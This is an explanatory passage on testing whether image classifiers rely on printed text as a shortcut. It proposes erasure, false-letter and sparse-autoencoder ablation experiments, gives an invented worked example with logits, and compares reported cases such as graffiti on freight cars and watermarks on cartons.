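To find out how people group objects, researchers can show them three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, did this with 1,854 objects. Their model gives each object a position on 49 dimensions, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two objects is the sum of the products of their positions. The probability that people leave $i$ and $j$ together and reject $k$ is

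$$P(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

One of the dimensions covers paper and other thin, flat things, many of which carry print. Menus and book jackets would both score highly on it, which gives the natural position some support. But the dimension does not separate lettering from paper, so it is not evidence that a printed shirt would be grouped with them or that a blank sheet would be left out.

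People may also see a similarity without using it. For example, if the similarity were 2 between menu and book jacket, 2.5 between menu and plate, and 0.5 between book jacket and plate, the model would predict that people pair the menu with the plate 57 per cent of the time and with the book jacket only 35 per cent. A better test would use the same objects with and without print. If people paired a shirt with a menu more often when both had lettering, the lettering would be the likely reason.

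Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same kind of analysis to VGG-16. They found that the network's dimensions were more often visual, while people's were more often related to meaning. A network might therefore group menus with book jackets because of how print looks, while people might group them because both are things to read.

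Agreement with people would not show whether a text grouping is justified. Many people would probably group a quill with a handwritten letter, because quills are used to write letters, but they would not call the letter a quill.

### A test procedure

The following procedure distinguishes these possibilities better than ordinary photographs can. It starts with photographs of menus, web sites, book jackets and objects outside the text classes, and records every class's logit for each version of each photograph.

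1. Erase the lettering and fill the gap from the surroundings. As a control, erase an equally large area without lettering.
2. Replace the lettering with false letters of the same size and colour, and in another version with scattered strokes.
3. Paste the original lettering onto other objects, such as shirts and boxes. As a control, paste a patch of similar contrast without strokes.
4. Switch off the suspected text feature for all versions, and compare the result with switching off random features that are about equally active.

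Logits are more useful here than probabilities, because a probability can change when evidence for a different class changes. Since only differences between logits matter, one should subtract the average change over unrelated classes from the change in each logit. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, also recommends the *margin*, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is negative when the prediction is wrong.

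| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Erasing text lowers the logits of all three text classes, and the control does not | Lettering is evidence for all three |
| The correct class still wins after erasing | Other features are sufficient |
| False letters restore the logits, and scattered strokes do not | The network uses text presence |
| Scattered strokes restore them too | The feature is closer to a stroke detector |
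| Neither restores them | The network may use text content or familiar letter shapes |
| Pasted text raises the book jacket logit, but the true class still wins | The evidence is too general but does not cause an error |
| Pasted text makes book jacket win | The network uses text as a shortcut |
| Switching off the feature removes the effect of text | The feature carries that effect |

Erasing text can mislead because the result may not look like a normal photograph. A black rectangle on a menu removes the words but also adds four sharp edges, which the network may respond to. Singla and Feizi avoided black regions for this reason and added random noise to the image instead. Sharma used blur, with a randomly chosen region of the same image as a control. But blurred or noisy lettering may still show that text is present, and filling in the erased area can leave smudges or an unusually empty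 page.

The size of the erased area matters too. When Singla and Feizi added noise to photographs of the jacamar, a bird, a standard ResNet-50 lost 21.5 percentage points of accuracy if the noise covered a spurious feature and none if it covered a core feature. But the spurious region received more noise in total. When both regions received about the same total, noise on the core feature caused the larger loss, 38.5 points. A menu covered in print and a T-shirt with one word would differ even more in text area, so each needs a control erasure as large as its own text.

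### Switching off a feature without damaging the rest

If the text feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, switching it off can introduce a different error, because the autoencoder does not reproduce the network's activations perfectly. Replacing the activations with its output may change the prediction even if every feature stays on. Sharma therefore also ran the experiment with no feature switched off and with a random feature switched off. Sharma also compared suppressing a feature only at its most active position with suppressing it everywhere. Suppressing it at one position would probably be too weak a test for print spread over a menu.

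Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, correct the error directly. They calculate the difference between the original activations $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, change the chosen feature, and add the difference back to the new reconstruction. If the feature has activation $f_k$ and direction $d_k$, setting it to zero gives

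$$x'=x-f_kd_k$$

Everything the autoencoder failed to capture stays unchanged. If the network then averages these activations and applies a single layer of weights, the logit of class $c$ falls by $\bar{f}_k(w_c\cdot d_k)$, where $\bar{f}_k$ is the feature's average activation over all positions and $w_c$ is the vector of weights into the class. If the average activation is 2 and $w_c\cdot d_k$ is 1.4 for book jacket, 1.2 for web site and 0 for jersey, the logits would fall by 2.8, 2.4 and 0, which would directly show that book jacket and web site share the feature.

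An investigator still needs to check what the feature responds to. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. A feature found using a few menus and book jackets could be just as misleading, and switching it off would then show the effect of something other than text.

### An invented example: a book jacket and a printed T-shirt

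Suppose a classifier has only three classes: book jacket, web site and jersey. Each cell in this table lists invented logits for these classes, in that order.

| Version | Photograph of a book jacket | Photograph of a printed T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0, 6.0, 1.0 | 6.0, 3.5, 5.0 |
| Text erased | 6.0, 3.5, 1.0 | 2.9, 1.0, 5.0 |
| False letters | 8.8, 5.8, 1.0 | 5.8, 3.3, 5.0 |
| Text feature off | 6.2, 3.6, 1.0 | 3.2, 1.1, 5.0 |
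| Text erased and feature off | 5.9, 3.4, 1.0 | 2.8, 0.9, 5.0 |

Text adds about 3 to the book jacket logit in both photographs. This does little harm in the photograph of the book jacket, where the probability of the correct class is 95 per cent with the text and 92 per cent without it. In the photograph of the T-shirt, the classifier gives book jacket a probability of 69 per cent with the text. Without the text, the top class is jersey, at 88 per cent.

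False letters have nearly the same effect as the original text, so the network hardly uses the words' meaning. Switching off the feature lowers the book jacket logit by 2.8 on each original, but by only 0.1 once the text is erased. About 2.7 of the 3.0 or 3.1 points therefore depend on both the lettering and the feature. A test with scattered strokes would still be needed to rule out that the feature is a stroke detector.

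The feature behaves in the same way in both photographs, and the error comes from how the classifier combines it with other evidence. There are several possible repairs. Neuhaus and colleagues propose SpuFix, which removes the positive contribution of a spurious pattern from the logit of one class:

$$z_k^{\text{new}}=z_k-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max(\alpha_l^{(k)},0)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious patterns for that class. Other classes can still use the same features. In three small sets of photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected without filtering by the network's predictions, SpuFix reduced the harmful errors of their robust ResNet-50 from 21 to 7 out of 30. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.6 points. For more accurate networks, the gains on the larger, filtered set were usually much smaller.

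In the invented example, removing the text feature's contribution to book jacket alone would correct the T-shirt's classification. But the feature would still contribute to web site, so the real book jacket would be classified correctly by a margin of only 0.2, with a probability of 55 per cent. This repair makes sense for graffiti on freight cars, but much less when the feature is core for the class.

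Another solution is to let lettering count as evidence for jersey as well. If the text feature also added 2.8 to that logit, the model would classify the T-shirt as a jersey with a probability of 85 per cent, and the book jacket would remain at about 95 per cent. The error would disappear because more classes would share the feature, which counts against the claim that sharing a text feature is a shortcut in itself.

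Training can also treat the same kind of region differently for different classes. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions of each training image and penalised the network for being sensitive to those areas. Accuracy with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0 to 63.9 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly. Such training could add noise to graffiti on freight cars but not to the titles on book jackets.

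### The reported cases compared

The table applies the four questions to cases from the experiments. The column about people contains plausible guesses, because the experiments did not test how people group these things.

| Evidence and label | Does text belong to the label? | Do other features separate the classes? | Does the prediction survive a change of text? | Would people group them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
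| Lettering on a cover, for book jacket | Yes, on most definitions | Only partly in BagNet-33, which confused jackets with web sites | Not tested by erasing | Probably, as printed matter |
| Lettering on a miniskirt, for book jacket | No | Not well enough in this photograph | Not tested, but the label was wrong | No |
| Lettering on a page, for web site | Usually | Unknown | Random strings raised the logit on other images | Probably, as things to read |
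| Print on a card, for menu | Yes for a printed menu, no for a meal | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps, though food is a rival link |
| Chinese watermark, for carton | No | Often not in ResNet-50 | No, adding it caused errors | Unlikely |
| Handwriting, for quill | No, it is what a quill produces | Not in most of the selected images | No, handwriting alone was often enough | Perhaps, because of their use |
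| Graffiti, for freight car | No, according to the workers' instructions | Not in the selected images | No, graffiti alone was enough | Unlikely |
| The word "iPod" on an apple, for iPod | No | Not with a fixed list of names | No | No |

The book jacket and miniskirt classes show the difference most clearly. Lettering is good evidence for a book jacket when it appears on a folded paper cover, but poor evidence when it appears on a skirt. The natural position explains why the feature is useful on the cover, and the shortcut position explains the error on the skirt. The neutral view can account for both if the same feature is responsible, which the experiments have not yet shown.

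The neutral view is less convincing for cartons. A feature for lettering in general has legitimate uses in many classes, but one that responds mainly to Chinese watermarks may have none in ImageNet. If so, removing it entirely would make more sense than correcting one class at a time. The same feature would be useful in a dataset with a class for Chinese signs.
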